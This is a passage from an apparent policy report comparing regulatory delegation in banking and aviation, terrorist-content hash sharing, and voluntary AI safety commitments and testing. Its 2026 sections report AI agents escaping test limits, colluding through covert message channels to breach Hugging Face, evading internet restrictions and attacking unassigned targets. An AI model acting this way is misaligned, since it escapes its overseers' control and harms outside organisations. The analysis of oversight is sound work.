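Foreign regulators abandoned that trust within three days. On 11 March 2019 China grounded the MAX, while the FAA said publicly that it was airworthy. Britain, the European Union, Australia and others banned it from their airspace the next day. The FAA's acting head said that its review showed no basis for grounding the plane. On 13 March Canada acted, citing satellite data that suggested the two flights were similar, and the United States followed a few hours later. Foreign regulators didn't need the FAA's permission because they had always had the power to ban the plane themselves.

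The MAX was grounded in the United States for 20 months. Europe's regulator carried out its own review and flight tests instead of simply accepting the FAA's second approval. It set some conditions of its own and let the plane return in January 2021, two months after the FAA did. Chinese airlines did not resume regular MAX flights until 2023.

A country that wants to rely on another's tests of an AI model would face the same problem. If AISI tested a model, a smaller country could save money by accepting the result. But it would need to know which results AISI produced itself and which it took from the company.

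### The defence of delegation, and the 2020 law

The FAA's acting head, Daniel Elwell, told the Senate in March 2019 that the agency would need about 10,000 more employees and $1.8bn to do all the delegated work itself. Expertise is also a difficulty, since the people who best understand a new flight-control system are often those who designed it. An expert committee appointed by the transport secretary concluded in January 2020 that delegation was effective and that the FAA should keep it. American airlines had also become very safe while the FAA was delegating. Between February 2009 and the first MAX crash, only one passenger died in an accident on a scheduled American airline.

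This is a good argument against abolishing delegation, but it doesn't justify the form delegation took after 2009, because much of the safety improvement came earlier, when the FAA chose the engineers and they reported to it. Another 10,000 officials might still have missed MCAS if Boeing had described it to them in the same way. The FAA needed to hear about the change and to have a few people who could understand what it meant.

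Congress kept delegation but tried to fix it with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which became law in December 2020. The act requires the FAA to approve each member of a company's certification unit and to provide the members with advisers from the agency's own staff. Companies must disclose safety-critical information, including details of any system that can move the controls without the pilot's command. The FAA may not delegate work on a critical feature until it has checked the company's assumptions about how pilots will react. The act also bans managers from interfering with the unit's members and protects manufacturers' employees who report safety problems.

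The law has not fixed Boeing's culture. In January 2024 a panel blew out of the side of an Alaska Airlines MAX in flight because workers had left out the bolts meant to hold it in place. Nobody died. A month later, an expert group the law had created reported that some members of Boeing's certification unit still feared retaliation. The FAA capped MAX production and sent more inspectors to the factory. It had already taken back the job of issuing each new plane's final certificate, and in September 2025 it let Boeing resume some of that work.

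Delegating a task is safer if the authority can take it back. The FAA could do so because it had kept the legal power and some of the staff. A government that leaves all testing of AI models to the companies would have neither the legal power nor the staff to take over if it needed to.

### Who did the six tasks

| Task | Basel capital rules | G20 reforms after 2008 | Boeing 737 MAX |
|---|---|---|---|
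| Setting limits | The Committee agreed on standards and governments made them law; large banks' models set part of each requirement | The G20 and the FSB agreed on principles; governments legislated | The FAA, through its design rules |
| Getting access | National supervisors, by law | National supervisors, who shared information in colleges | The FAA by law, though it relied heavily on what Boeing submitted |
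| Checking claims | National supervisors approved models; the Committee compared banks and graded members' rules | FSB members reviewed one another's rules | Mostly Boeing employees acting for the FAA; foreign authorities largely accepted the result |
| Reporting incidents | Banks, to their national supervisors | National supervisors, to one another | Airlines and Boeing, to the FAA; independent investigators examined the crashes |
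| Stopping dangerous activity | National supervisors, who could restrict or close a bank | National authorities; the FSB had no such power | The FAA, or any other country in its own airspace |
| Penalising breaches | National supervisors punished banks; the Committee could only publish a poor grade for a member | Governments punished companies; published lists embarrassed countries | The FAA through fines; prosecutors and courts |

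## Company forums and AI summits, 2017 to 2025

National authorities could ground the 737 MAX because the law already gave them control of their airspace. They had much less control over social networks in the mid-2010s, when Islamic State used them to circulate recruitment films and videos of killings. When one company removed a video, the group's supporters uploaded it to another company's site. In December 2016 Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube announced that they would help one another find such copies. The following June, a few weeks after G7 leaders urged internet companies to do more, the four founded the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT). The AI arrangements of 2023 to 2025 took a similar course, from an industry forum and summit promises to an EU law.

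### Sharing fingerprints of terrorist videos

Members of the forum share digital fingerprints, or hashes, of terrorist material. A hash is a number calculated from a file, and nobody can turn it back into the original, as GIFCT explains. Companies can therefore compare what they have found without sharing the videos or any user information.

There are two main types of hash. A cryptographic hash changes completely if someone alters a single pixel, so it finds only exact copies. A perceptual hash changes only slightly when the picture changes slightly. PDQ, a perceptual method, turns an image into 256 ones and zeros, and a company might treat two images as a match if no more than about 30 digits differ. A higher limit catches more altered copies but also more innocent pictures.

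Suppose Facebook removes a video that meets the forum's criteria and adds its hash to the shared database. YouTube's software then finds a close match among new uploads. According to GIFCT's *Advances in Hashing for Counterterrorism*, YouTube can review its copy against its own terms. It does not have to remove the copy, because each member decides how to use the database, as GIFCT's *What is the hash-sharing database?* (2022) explains.

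### What the Christchurch attack exposed

On 15 March 2019 a gunman killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and broadcast part of the attack live on Facebook for 17 minutes. By Facebook's account, fewer than 200 people watched live and none of them reported it during the broadcast. Facebook's software did not detect the attack, and the database could not match the video because it was new. Facebook removed the video after the New Zealand police called.

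Other people had already saved copies of the video. Facebook removed about 1.5 million copies in the first 24 hours and said it had stopped 1.2 million of them at upload, so roughly 300,000 got through. Users had cropped the video or filmed it off a screen, and the companies eventually shared hashes for more than 800 visibly different versions. A shared list works only for what someone has already found, and AI companies that warn each other about known misuse face the same problem when new kinds appear.

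Two months later New Zealand's prime minister, Jacinda Ardern, and the French president, Emmanuel Macron, brought governments and companies together in Paris. Seventeen countries, the European Commission and eight companies adopted the Christchurch Call, a set of voluntary commitments. Governments promised to enforce their laws against terrorist content while respecting free expression. Companies promised to act faster against live broadcasts of attacks, explain their rules and report publicly on what they removed. The United States supported the aims but declined to sign, citing free speech, and then signed in 2021.

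As a result, the forum became a separate organisation in 2020, with its own staff and a former director of the US National Counterterrorism Center as its head. Officials and independent experts joined an advisory committee, but the founding companies kept control of the board. Members also agreed on an emergency procedure for alerting one another to a new attack video and sharing its hashes. GIFCT (2024) reports that it activated its incident procedures in 2023 after a live-streamed shooting in Louisville, Kentucky, and after the Hamas attack of 7 October.

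The response to the May 2022 attack in Buffalo, New York, gave some indication of how much this had helped. The streaming service Twitch cut off the gunman's broadcast within two minutes of the first shots, far faster than Facebook had acted in 2019. But a copy on Streamable, a smaller site, drew more than three million views before the site removed it.

### Removals that outsiders could not check

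The database grew to about 390,000 distinct items by the end of 2023. That total shows how much the members had catalogued, but it is a poor measure of how much terrorist material they had kept off the internet. When the database was much smaller, Counter Extremism Project's *GIFCT Webinar Reveals Little About Use of Hashing Database* complained that the forum would not disclose how much content its members had found, blocked or removed with the hashes.

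Human rights groups worried about the opposite error, that companies would remove evidence of abuses. A video of an execution has the same hash whether one account posts it as propaganda or another posts it as evidence of a war crime. Human Rights Watch found in 2020 that 11% of the social media posts it had cited as evidence of abuses since 2007 had disappeared. Some users may have deleted their own posts, and the group could not tell how many removals came from the shared database. But a mistaken entry could spread one company's error to the others, and nobody outside the forum could check the entries for mistakes. The legal scholar Evelyn Douek called arrangements of this kind "content cartels".

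Publishing the whole database would help people alter a video just enough to escape detection. A few independent reviewers could still examine a sample in confidence, much as NRC inspectors could read INPO's evaluations at the plant. The forum later asked a university research consortium how to make the database more transparent and accurate, and planned to carry out the consortium's recommendations during 2025, according to VOX-Pol's *Hash-Sharing Database Review*.

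The European Union went further with a law that took effect in June 2022. An authority in any member state can order a company to remove terrorist content within one hour, and a company that systematically fails to comply risks a fine of up to 4% of its worldwide turnover. To protect users, the law exempts journalism and research and requires companies to publish yearly figures, offer a way to complain, and keep removed material for six months in case of an appeal.

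The European Commission had proposed this law in September 2018, before the Christchurch attack, so it was not simply a response to it. It also did not replace the forum, since companies still do most of the searching. Critics feared that a small company with an hour to comply with an order would delete content before assessing it, which is a real drawback of backing a voluntary system with heavy fines.

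### Sunak's case for testing before legislating

On 24 May 2023 the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, met the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. According to their joint statement in the UK government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023), they discussed voluntary safety measures and risks ranging from disinformation to existential threats. The executives agreed to work closely with a new government taskforce, which had £100m in initial funding. In June Sunak announced that the three companies would give Britain early or priority access to their models for safety research.

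That October, Sunak (2023) said in *Prime Minister's speech on AI* that only the developers were testing their models for safety, that they did not always understand what the models might become capable of, and that they were competing to build the best ones quickly. He argued that the public should therefore not rely on companies "marking their own homework", and that only governments could properly assess risks to national security. But he also asked how anyone could write sensible laws for something they did not yet fully understand. He proposed building expertise inside government first, and announced an AI Safety Institute to do the testing.

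Some experts thought the two halves of the speech conflicted. One, responding through the Science Media Centre, said Sunak seemed content to let companies keep marking their own homework, because he had proposed no mechanism to limit the harms that testers might find. In Oxford Sparks' *Oxford AI experts respond to PM Rishi Sunak speech* (2023), Brent Mittelstadt of the Oxford Internet Institute called the claim of ignorance "overly bleak", because researchers had spent years studying how AI works and what risks it poses.

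Sunak's argument is strongest against detailed technical rules. A 2023 law that fixed the exact tests every model must pass might have been out of date within a year. The argument is much weaker against a law requiring developers to let the government examine their models. Parliament can require this without understanding the models, and officials' lack of understanding makes the examination more necessary.

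### What companies agreed to at Bletchley

In November 2023 British Prime Minister Rishi Sunak hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. On the first day the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, published a joint declaration on the risks of AI. On the second day the EU and ten countries met with Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google and Google DeepMind, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI to discuss testing. China was not part of this smaller group.

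British officials described the outcome of that meeting differently. Sunak (2023), in *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, called it a landmark agreement to test new models before release. The chair's summary of the whole summit, published by the UK government, also says that participants "agreed to state-led testing". The statement from the session itself, the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), is more cautious. It says that participants recognise the importance of collaborating on tests, and that governments recognise their increasing role in ensuring that someone outside the company tests its models before and after release.

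The statement does not commit any named company to handing over a particular model. It sets no date or length of access and does not cover what should happen if a test finds something dangerous. TechMarketView (2023) welcomed the testing plan but noted that it was not legally binding. The vagueness probably helped attract so many signatories, but it later made it hard to tell whether a company had broken its commitments.

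Britain's AI Safety Institute (AISI) grew out of the taskforce and launched at the summit. The UK government's founding paper, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), states that the institute will not declare any system safe and takes no responsibility for release decisions. The institute became the AI Security Institute in February 2025.

### Promises in Washington, and an industry forum

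In July 2023 the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more companies joined in September, and Apple followed in July 2024. The companies promised, among other things, to have people inside and outside the company attack their models to find weaknesses, to guard the model weights, to pay outsiders who report flaws and to publish reports on what their models can and can't safely do. The weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who copies them has the model.

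The July group's promises covered only models more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 and anything else then on the market, while the September group's covered any model more powerful than the signing company's own best. Two companies could therefore sign what looked like the same document but commit to different things.

Five days after the July announcement, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. It resembles the counter-terrorism forum more than INPO, because it does not inspect or rate its members. The resemblance is not entirely accidental, since the new forum's first executive director, Chris Meserole, had co-written a chapter on expanding the hash database for a report by GIFCT (2021). The Frontier Model Forum publishes technical reports on subjects such as safety testing, and in March 2025 it announced that its members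 had agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities.

Competition law makes it harder for AI companies to share warnings with each other, because rivals who exchange information can be suspected of collusion. AISI's founding paper suggested that the institute could act as a trusted intermediary between companies. This would also let a public body see the warnings, which a forum made up only of companies would not do.

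### The Seoul commitments

South Korea and Britain co-hosted the next summit in May 2024. Sixteen companies, from the United States, China, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates, France and Canada, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined later. Each promised to publish a safety policy by the following summit, in Paris in February 2025. The policy had to identify the level at which a risk became intolerable and explain how the company would stay below it. Each company also promised not to develop or release a model if it could not keep the risks below that level.

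On paper this was the strongest promise of the period, because it covered stopping as well as testing. But each company set its own thresholds and judged whether it had crossed them. By March 2025, 12 of the 20 signatories had published a policy, according to METR, a research organisation that tests AI models. Responsible Care had also let companies choose their own targets, but the AI companies had to publish policies that outsiders could read and compare.

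The companies also promised public transparency, except where information would increase risk or disclose sensitive commercial details. They agreed to explain how, "if at all", outsiders such as governments took part in assessing risk, so a company could meet this commitment by saying that no government had tested its model.

### How AISI tests a model

AISI chooses which models it wants to test. In February 2024 it had two dozen researchers and could not examine every release, so it estimated a model's danger from the computing power used in training and how widely available the model would be. It can test a released model much as any customer can, but it needs the developer's permission to test an unreleased one.

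Testing usually starts with automated questions. UK AISI's *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* (2024) gives the example of 101 microbiology questions, on which leading models went from about 5% correct in 2021 to 60% in 2023. Testers use the results to decide where to look more closely. Specialists then try to get harmful help from the model and to break the safeguards meant to prevent this. Researchers also test whether people do better at a harmful task with the model than with a search engine. They also give models tools such as a web browser and see how much the models can do on their own.

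The developer decides what AISI sees. A tester with only the finished product can find out whether it refuses a dangerous request, but may learn little about what it could do without its safeguards. To learn that, the tester needs a version trained without refusals. Knowing how the safeguards work also helps the tester judge them. OpenAI and Anthropic both said in September 2025 that they had given AISI and its American counterpart this deeper access, and that they had fixed weaknesses the testers found. These are the companies' own accounts, but they describe specific repairs and are good evidence that voluntary testing can improve a product.

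No rule sets how long AISI has to test a model. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI was giving its own staff and outside testers days for work that had once taken months. OpenAI replied that it had made its tests more efficient. A week may be enough to rerun automated questions on a slightly improved model, but it leaves specialists little time to plan an attack on a new one.

The developer also decides whether to release a model. In late 2024, UK AISI and the American institute tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release and found that publicly known tricks routinely got past its safeguards. They published this finding after the release. AISI keeps its methods confidential so that nobody can train a model to pass its tests, and it keeps much of its other work secret because the results are sensitive. It stresses that its tests are not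 "government safety certificates".

In May 2024 the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, published *Safety first?*, which argued that AISI's approach was failing to provide proper assurance of safety and called for legal powers to replace voluntary access. It also said AISI should work with the regulators of particular sectors, because a model's safety depends on where people use it. A general test of medical knowledge, for instance, would not show whether a hospital could rely on the model to triage emergency patients.

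### Institutes in other countries

The United States announced its own safety institute at the time of the Bletchley summit. In April 2024 the United States and the UK agreed to test models jointly and share access to them, according to UK AISI. Japan, Canada, France, South Korea and Singapore set up similar institutes, which the OECD says followed the British model. An international network of institutes first met in San Francisco in November 2024, and Australia, Kenya and the EU also took part.

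In its first joint exercise, the network tested Llama 3.1, which Meta had released for anyone to download. This was a sensible choice because the institutes could compare their methods without asking a company for access. The exercise did not show whether a developer would let ten governments test an unreleased model, or would prefer to work with one or two and have the rest accept the results. The network is not based on a treaty and cannot require companies to take part.

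Its members' priorities also diverged. By mid-2025 both founding institutes had dropped "safety" from their names, and the American one had become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Both kept testing models, but the new names reflected their governments' greater interest in national security and growth.

### The models that AISI may not have seen

In May 2024 the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee said it was concerned by suggestions that, despite the Bletchley agreement, AISI had been unable to test some companies' models before release. The committee did not establish which companies, if any, had refused. It asked the next government to name them and publish their reasons.

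Computer Weekly's *UK AI Safety Institute to open San Francisco branch* reported that AISI declined to say which models from which companies it had tested, so outsiders could not tell whether a company had refused access or had granted it without AISI saying so. Keeping test methods confidential is reasonable, but it is harder to see the danger in publishing a model's name and the dates its testing began and ended.

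Access improved afterwards. Besides Claude 3.5 Sonnet, AISI tested OpenAI's o1 before its public release in December 2024. At least two companies therefore kept the promise they had made at Bletchley, though they did so about a year later, and nothing had required them to act sooner.

### Scoring sixteen companies against their promises

The most systematic check of this period is *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025). It split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company had a programme to detect insider threats, and applied them to 16 companies, producing 480 scores. Two researchers separately assessed each company on each question. They agreed on 76% of the scores, and the whole team discussed the rest. They used only what the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024.

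The average company scored 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%), while Apple, which had signed a year later than most of the others, scored 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum took the top six places and averaged 74%, against 41% for the rest. This is weak evidence that belonging to the forum raised their scores, because its members were also the largest developers, and some of the promises suited them better than companies that mostly build products on other firms' models.

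A zero in this study means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence. The company may have done nothing, or it may have done the work without disclosing it, and which is more likely depends on the promise. On protecting model weights, 11 of the 16 companies scored zero and the average was 17%. (One passage in the paper gives 22.9%, but the individual scores fit the lower figure.) A company may well have good security that it does not want to describe publicly, because the details could help thieves. Wang and colleagues accept this, but point out that each of the three security criteria was met by at least one company, so the others could probably disclose more without much danger.

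A lack of public disclosure is stronger evidence of inaction on the promise to reward people who report flaws. Eight companies scored zero on that promise, and the average was 34%. A reward scheme works only if outsiders know about it, so a company with no public record of one has probably not set it up.

The scores can also overstate how well companies kept their promises. The highest average, 92%, was for labelling AI-generated images and sound, but companies that made neither got those points automatically. Every company reported what its models could do, something it also does to market them. No company convinced the researchers that it had helped citizens understand the technology. Some promises, such as the one to protect children, were too vague to judge with confidence.

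A high score also does not show that the commitments changed what a company did. Unlike King and Lenox, Wang and colleagues scored only signatories, at a single date, and OpenAI might have done most of what earned it 83% without the White House commitments. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies publish a report six months after making a commitment, saying what they did and whether they would have done it anyway. They also want governments to write more precise commitments and state in advance what evidence would prove that a company had kept them.

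### The Gemini 2.5 Pro complaint

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public on 25 March 2025 without a safety report, and said that the model beat rival systems on standard tests. Within days the company had opened it to all free users. A Google executive nevertheless said on 3 April that the release was "experimental" and that a report would follow once the model was ready for full launch. Fortune (2025) judged that the model almost certainly fell under Google's White House promise to publish such reports.

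A short document called a model card appeared 22 days after the release. According to TIME, it had only a brief section on safety tests. A version published on 28 April described the tests in more detail and concluded that the model had improved significantly in areas such as hacking but was not yet dangerous. It mentioned outside testers but did not name them.

On 29 August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians, including members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures, accused Google DeepMind of breaking the Seoul commitments. Their *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025), organised by PauseAI UK, which campaigns for a halt to frontier development, called the release "a troubling breach of trust". The signatories asked the company to count a model as deployed once the public can use it, publish a timetable for safety reports, and state which governments and independent bodies had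 tested each release and when.

Google replied that it was keeping its public commitments. In a statement quoted in Nolan (2025), *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*, the company said its models, Gemini 2.5 among them, went through "rigorous safety checks, including by U.K. AISI". It also told TIME that Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis had examined the model. But it said AISI had received the model only after the release on 25 March.

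The complaint concerned a clear failure to disclose and a possible failure to act. Google published no detailed account of its safety tests until more than a month after the release, when hundreds of millions of people could already use the model, and for months the company would not say whether AISI had been involved. The Seoul text set no deadline, so Google can claim to have complied with its wording, but calling such a wide release experimental was a poor excuse for the delay.

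Whether Google failed to act is less certain. Google says it ran its own safety tests before the release, and nothing published contradicts that. Giving AISI access late did not clearly breach the Seoul commitments, under which companies were to use independent evaluators "as appropriate". But it is hard to reconcile with the Bletchley statement, in which Google DeepMind had joined governments in recognising the importance of outside tests before as well as after release. If AISI had found a serious danger in April, the model would already have been in use.

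Other companies' safety reporting also fell short. Nolan reports that Meta's document on its Llama 4 model was about as thin as Google's, and that OpenAI published no safety report for GPT-4.1 because it did not regard the model as frontier. OpenAI also took 22 days to publish its report on a research tool, and by late August xAI had published none for Grok 4, released in July. Each company decided whether the promise applied and when it was due. In the compliance condition, p was high because anyone could see that a report was missing, but F was only some bad publicity.

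### The EU's code of practice

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 turned several of these promises into legal duties. Independent experts drafted a code of practice explaining how companies could meet them, after consulting about a thousand participants from industry, universities and campaign groups. The European Commission published the code on 10 July 2025, and the duties took effect on 2 August. This is a form of co-regulation. The code is voluntary, but a company that refuses to sign it must still obey the act and show by other means that it does.

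The code's safety chapter covers only the most capable models. The developer must write a policy on severe risks, much as the Seoul signatories had promised, and must normally give the EU's AI Office a report on each model before putting it on the market. It must bring in independent evaluators unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or no qualified evaluator is available. It has between two and 15 days to report a serious incident, depending on the type of harm. Gemini's missing report would have been much harder to excuse under these rules. But the public may see only a summary, so the code helps the regulator more than it helps researchers like Wang and colleagues.

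The companies that signed included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Meta refused, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the act. xAI signed the chapter on safety and security but not those on transparency and copyright. None of the big Chinese developers was on the first list of signatories.

Companies that signed got a simpler way to prove compliance and some goodwill from the regulator. Meta refused and faced little immediate consequence, because the Commission could not fine developers of general-purpose models until August 2026.

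### Who did the six tasks

| Task | Counter-terrorism forum and Christchurch Call | EU law on terrorist content | White House, Bletchley and Seoul promises | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setting limits | The forum wrote criteria for the database; each company applied its own rules | EU legislators | Each company, within broad promises | EU legislators set the duties; experts wrote the code; companies set risk thresholds |
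| Getting access | Members only | National authorities, by law | AISI and other institutes, with the company's consent | The AI Office, with legal powers from August 2026 |
| Checking claims | Mostly the companies | National authorities, and courts on appeal | Companies; institutes tested some models; researchers read what companies published | Companies and independent evaluators, reporting to the AI Office |
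| Reporting incidents | Members alerted one another | Companies told the authorities about imminent threats to life | Companies, if they chose | Companies, to the AI Office within set deadlines |
| Stopping dangerous activity | Each company | National authorities, by removal order | Each company | The company, or the Commission from August 2026 |
| Penalising breaches | Nobody, apart from public criticism | National authorities, through fines | Nobody, apart from public criticism | The Commission, through fines from August 2026 |

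## Incidents, access disputes and new promises by AI companies in 2026

The problems in 2026 were more serious than the dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro's late safety report. AI agents, models that can carry out long tasks on computers with little supervision, broke into the systems of real organisations during tests. The US government cut off foreign access to two leading models, and Anthropic released another without letting AISI test it first. Anthropic also withdrew an old promise at the start of the year, and the companies made new ones in the autumn.

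### Anthropic's pledge to pause

The pledge dates from the first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. Anthropic promised to test its models for dangerous abilities, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, and to hold back any model that was too risky until it had strong enough safeguards. It also sorted models into levels and promised to define the fourth by the time it reached the third.

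That last promise had already weakened by May 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with third-level protections. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that the company's policy then set capability thresholds for the fourth level but lacked the detailed warning signs promised in 2023. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the 2023 text was outdated and that the company had changed the system in October 2024.

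Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite went further and made the company's pledge to pause depend on how far ahead of its rivals it was. It also introduced a roadmap of safety goals and regular risk reports.

Anthropic's main reason was competition. It argued that if a careful company stopped while others carried on, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do useful safety research. It also argued that no company could achieve some of the strongest protections alone, and that governments had been slow to act.

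The argument about competition is strong, but outsiders have more to do under the new policy, because they have to judge the quality of Anthropic's reports to know whether it is managing a risk. In May, METR (2026) published a review of the part of the February report on AI automating AI research, and did not think the report adequately supported its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how people used the model, which METR considered weak evidence because of its sample size, coarse questions and framing. METR cannot delay a release, and in June Anthropic launched Fable 5 for general use, as a more restricted version of its most advanced model, Mythos 5.

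### The attack on Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a website where people share AI models and datasets. Intruders broke into its systems between 11 and 13 July, and the company disclosed the attack on 16 July. On 20 July OpenAI found that its agents had probably carried out the attack, according to its August technical report. The agents had been taking a cybersecurity test and had escaped the test's limits.

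METR investigated with OpenAI's cooperation and found that about 1,200 agents, which the test should have kept apart, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought they were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored, not to steal the answers. OpenAI seems to have had some warning. According to Eastern Eye, the company's researchers had already closed one channel that agents were using to leave each other messages, and the agents found another.

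OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research (which studies how to control AI systems) published their reports on 26 August, about six weeks after the attack. The public learned a lot from the reports, but METR and Redwood depended on OpenAI to give them access. The US National Transportation Safety Board, by contrast, can investigate a plane crash without the manufacturer's permission.

Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, says in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that testing the finished model would not have prevented the attack, because the trouble arose much earlier in development. It also says that many risks depend on a company's procedures as much as on the model, so an outsider who sees only the model cannot assess them. Pre-deployment access, including AISI's, has this limitation even when a company grants it in full.

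### What OpenAI paused

On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it was preparing to release. Reinforcement learning is a part of training in which a model improves by trial and error. OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August, and began releasing its new flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, on 3 September.

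On 20 September an agent in another training run got past a restriction on its internet access and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run. The Press Trust of India reported that by 25 September the company had said it would also pause all other training, testing and use of its most capable models that involved tools. The Associated Press linked the pause instead to incidents over the summer in which agents had probed US government websites. A few days later the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

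No regulator had ordered these pauses, and they presumably delayed OpenAI's work and cost it money, so they are good evidence that a company will sometimes stop voluntarily. But OpenAI also decided when it was safe to start again, and the second serious lapse came only 23 days after it had restarted its largest run. It promised to end the September pause once it was confident that it had additional safeguards, which it would again judge for itself.

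Other companies also paused or delayed some of their work. Anthropic said at the end of August that it had halted cybersecurity tests by outside evaluators and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in September that his company had delayed a model over safety and security concerns, although he did not think the whole industry needed to slow down.

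### How late the warnings came

Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that three of its models had breached three real organisations during badly configured tests. The tests went back to April, according to the Anadolu Agency, so the public learned of the earliest ones three to four months later. The announcement came ten days after OpenAI traced the Hugging Face attack to its own agents, which suggests that OpenAI's finding prompted Anthropic to check its records or publish what it already knew. By 9 September Anthropic had disclosed a fourth incident.

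IT Pro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* lists the hacking of an Australian government website among the admissions that followed the Hugging Face attack. The intrusion involved Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and the government learned of it only after a delay. A foreign government in that position has to rely on the company to notice the intrusion, decide that it matters and report it.

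AISI, a public body, made a similar mistake in July, when it gave models unrestricted internet access during a test without supervising them closely enough. Of the 122 AI systems in the test, 10 targeted real websites instead of simulated ones. Eastern Eye reports that none of the attempts did real harm. AISI halted some of its testing, including further work on Anthropic's Mythos, and reported the incident to two other public bodies, the National Cyber Security Centre and the Information Commissioner's Office.

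Nobody knows how many incidents remain undisclosed. In November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI and called the Hugging Face attack one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control, IT Pro reported. That is an allegation, and some of the incidents may be minor. But if the count is even roughly right, the public learned of only a small share of them through voluntary disclosure. The suit could also bring OpenAI more serious consequences for its failures than bad publicity alone would.

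Chi Onwurah, who chairs the UK House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, wrote to the government in September to ask what reporting requirements applied to such incidents and whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient (*AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). The EU code's reporting deadline of at most 15 days would have produced a warning much sooner than Anthropic's disclosure did, if the code had covered those breaches and Anthropic had known about them. A deadline would have helped Hugging Face less, because OpenAI took a week to discover that it had anything to report.

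### The June cut-off

On 12 June Anthropic switched off Mythos 5 and Fable 5 for all customers, only a few days after Fable 5 went on sale. Solicitors Journal's *What Anthropic's model shutdown means for AI law and contracts* (2026) says the company reportedly did so because the US government had told it to limit both models to US nationals, even among its own staff.

The order followed a warning from Amazon. According to Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, an Amazon researcher had found a way around Fable's safeguards that might help someone carry out cyberattacks, and Amazon's chief executive told officials. Anthropic noted that the same weakness affected models that had been on the market for months. Two weeks later the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, let trusted companies and agencies on a list use Mythos 5, along with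 their foreign employees and Anthropic's own.

Reddie explains that the legal basis was uncertain. Export controls normally apply to goods, software or technical information that crosses a border. Fable's weights stayed in the United States, and foreigners used the model over the internet, so officials had to treat access to a service as an export.

The cut-off nevertheless worked immediately. Solicitors Journal compares it with the American attempt to restrict strong encryption in the 1990s, which failed because anyone could soon get good encryption software for free. Anthropic can cut off a customer within minutes because its models run on computers it controls. Access to AI may become similarly hard to restrict if models that anyone can download catch up with the leading ones.

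Other governments took the episode as a warning. Manthorpe, in *Andy Burnham's AI Question*, describes "a major panic among non-US thinkers on AI". The European Commission said security was a shared problem and restrictions should not discriminate against partners, according to Minval Politika's *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*, a Russian-language summary of a Financial Times article. Even if a company is willing to serve or cooperate with a foreign government, Washington can stop it at short notice. This affects testing as well as ordinary use, because AISI is a foreign government body.

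### The model that AISI did not get

Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September for approved partners only, with looser safeguards than its general products. About a week later the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had not given the model to the UK's AISI for testing before release, although American organisations had received it. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) also reported the decision. According to IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, this was the first time AISI had missed out on testing an Anthropic model before release.

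A British government source told the Financial Times that national security officials feared AISI would no longer get the most advanced models. Some suspected that Anthropic had acted at Washington's request. Nobody has confirmed this, and Anthropic declined to comment. The week before, the company had said it was coordinating with the US government to give more partners in the US and abroad access as quickly as possible. AISI's suspension of work on Mythos after its July lapse might also have contributed, but no one involved has said so.

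The Cabinet Office did not explain the decision either. Its spokesperson told IT Pro that AISI continued to work closely with Anthropic, and that the week before, AISI had tested "OpenAI's most powerful model GPT-6 Astra before public release".

The Astra test showed that AISI can learn more when a company cooperates. OpenAI let AISI use the model with the filters for dangerous cybersecurity requests switched off. The Next Web reported that Astra attacked targets outside its assignment, without being asked, in 29.2% of runs in a simulated environment, compared with 6.3% for an earlier model. The public version refuses advanced cybersecurity requests, so a tester with only that version could not easily have measured this. AISI published the result on 28 September, more than three weeks after OpenAI began releasing the model.

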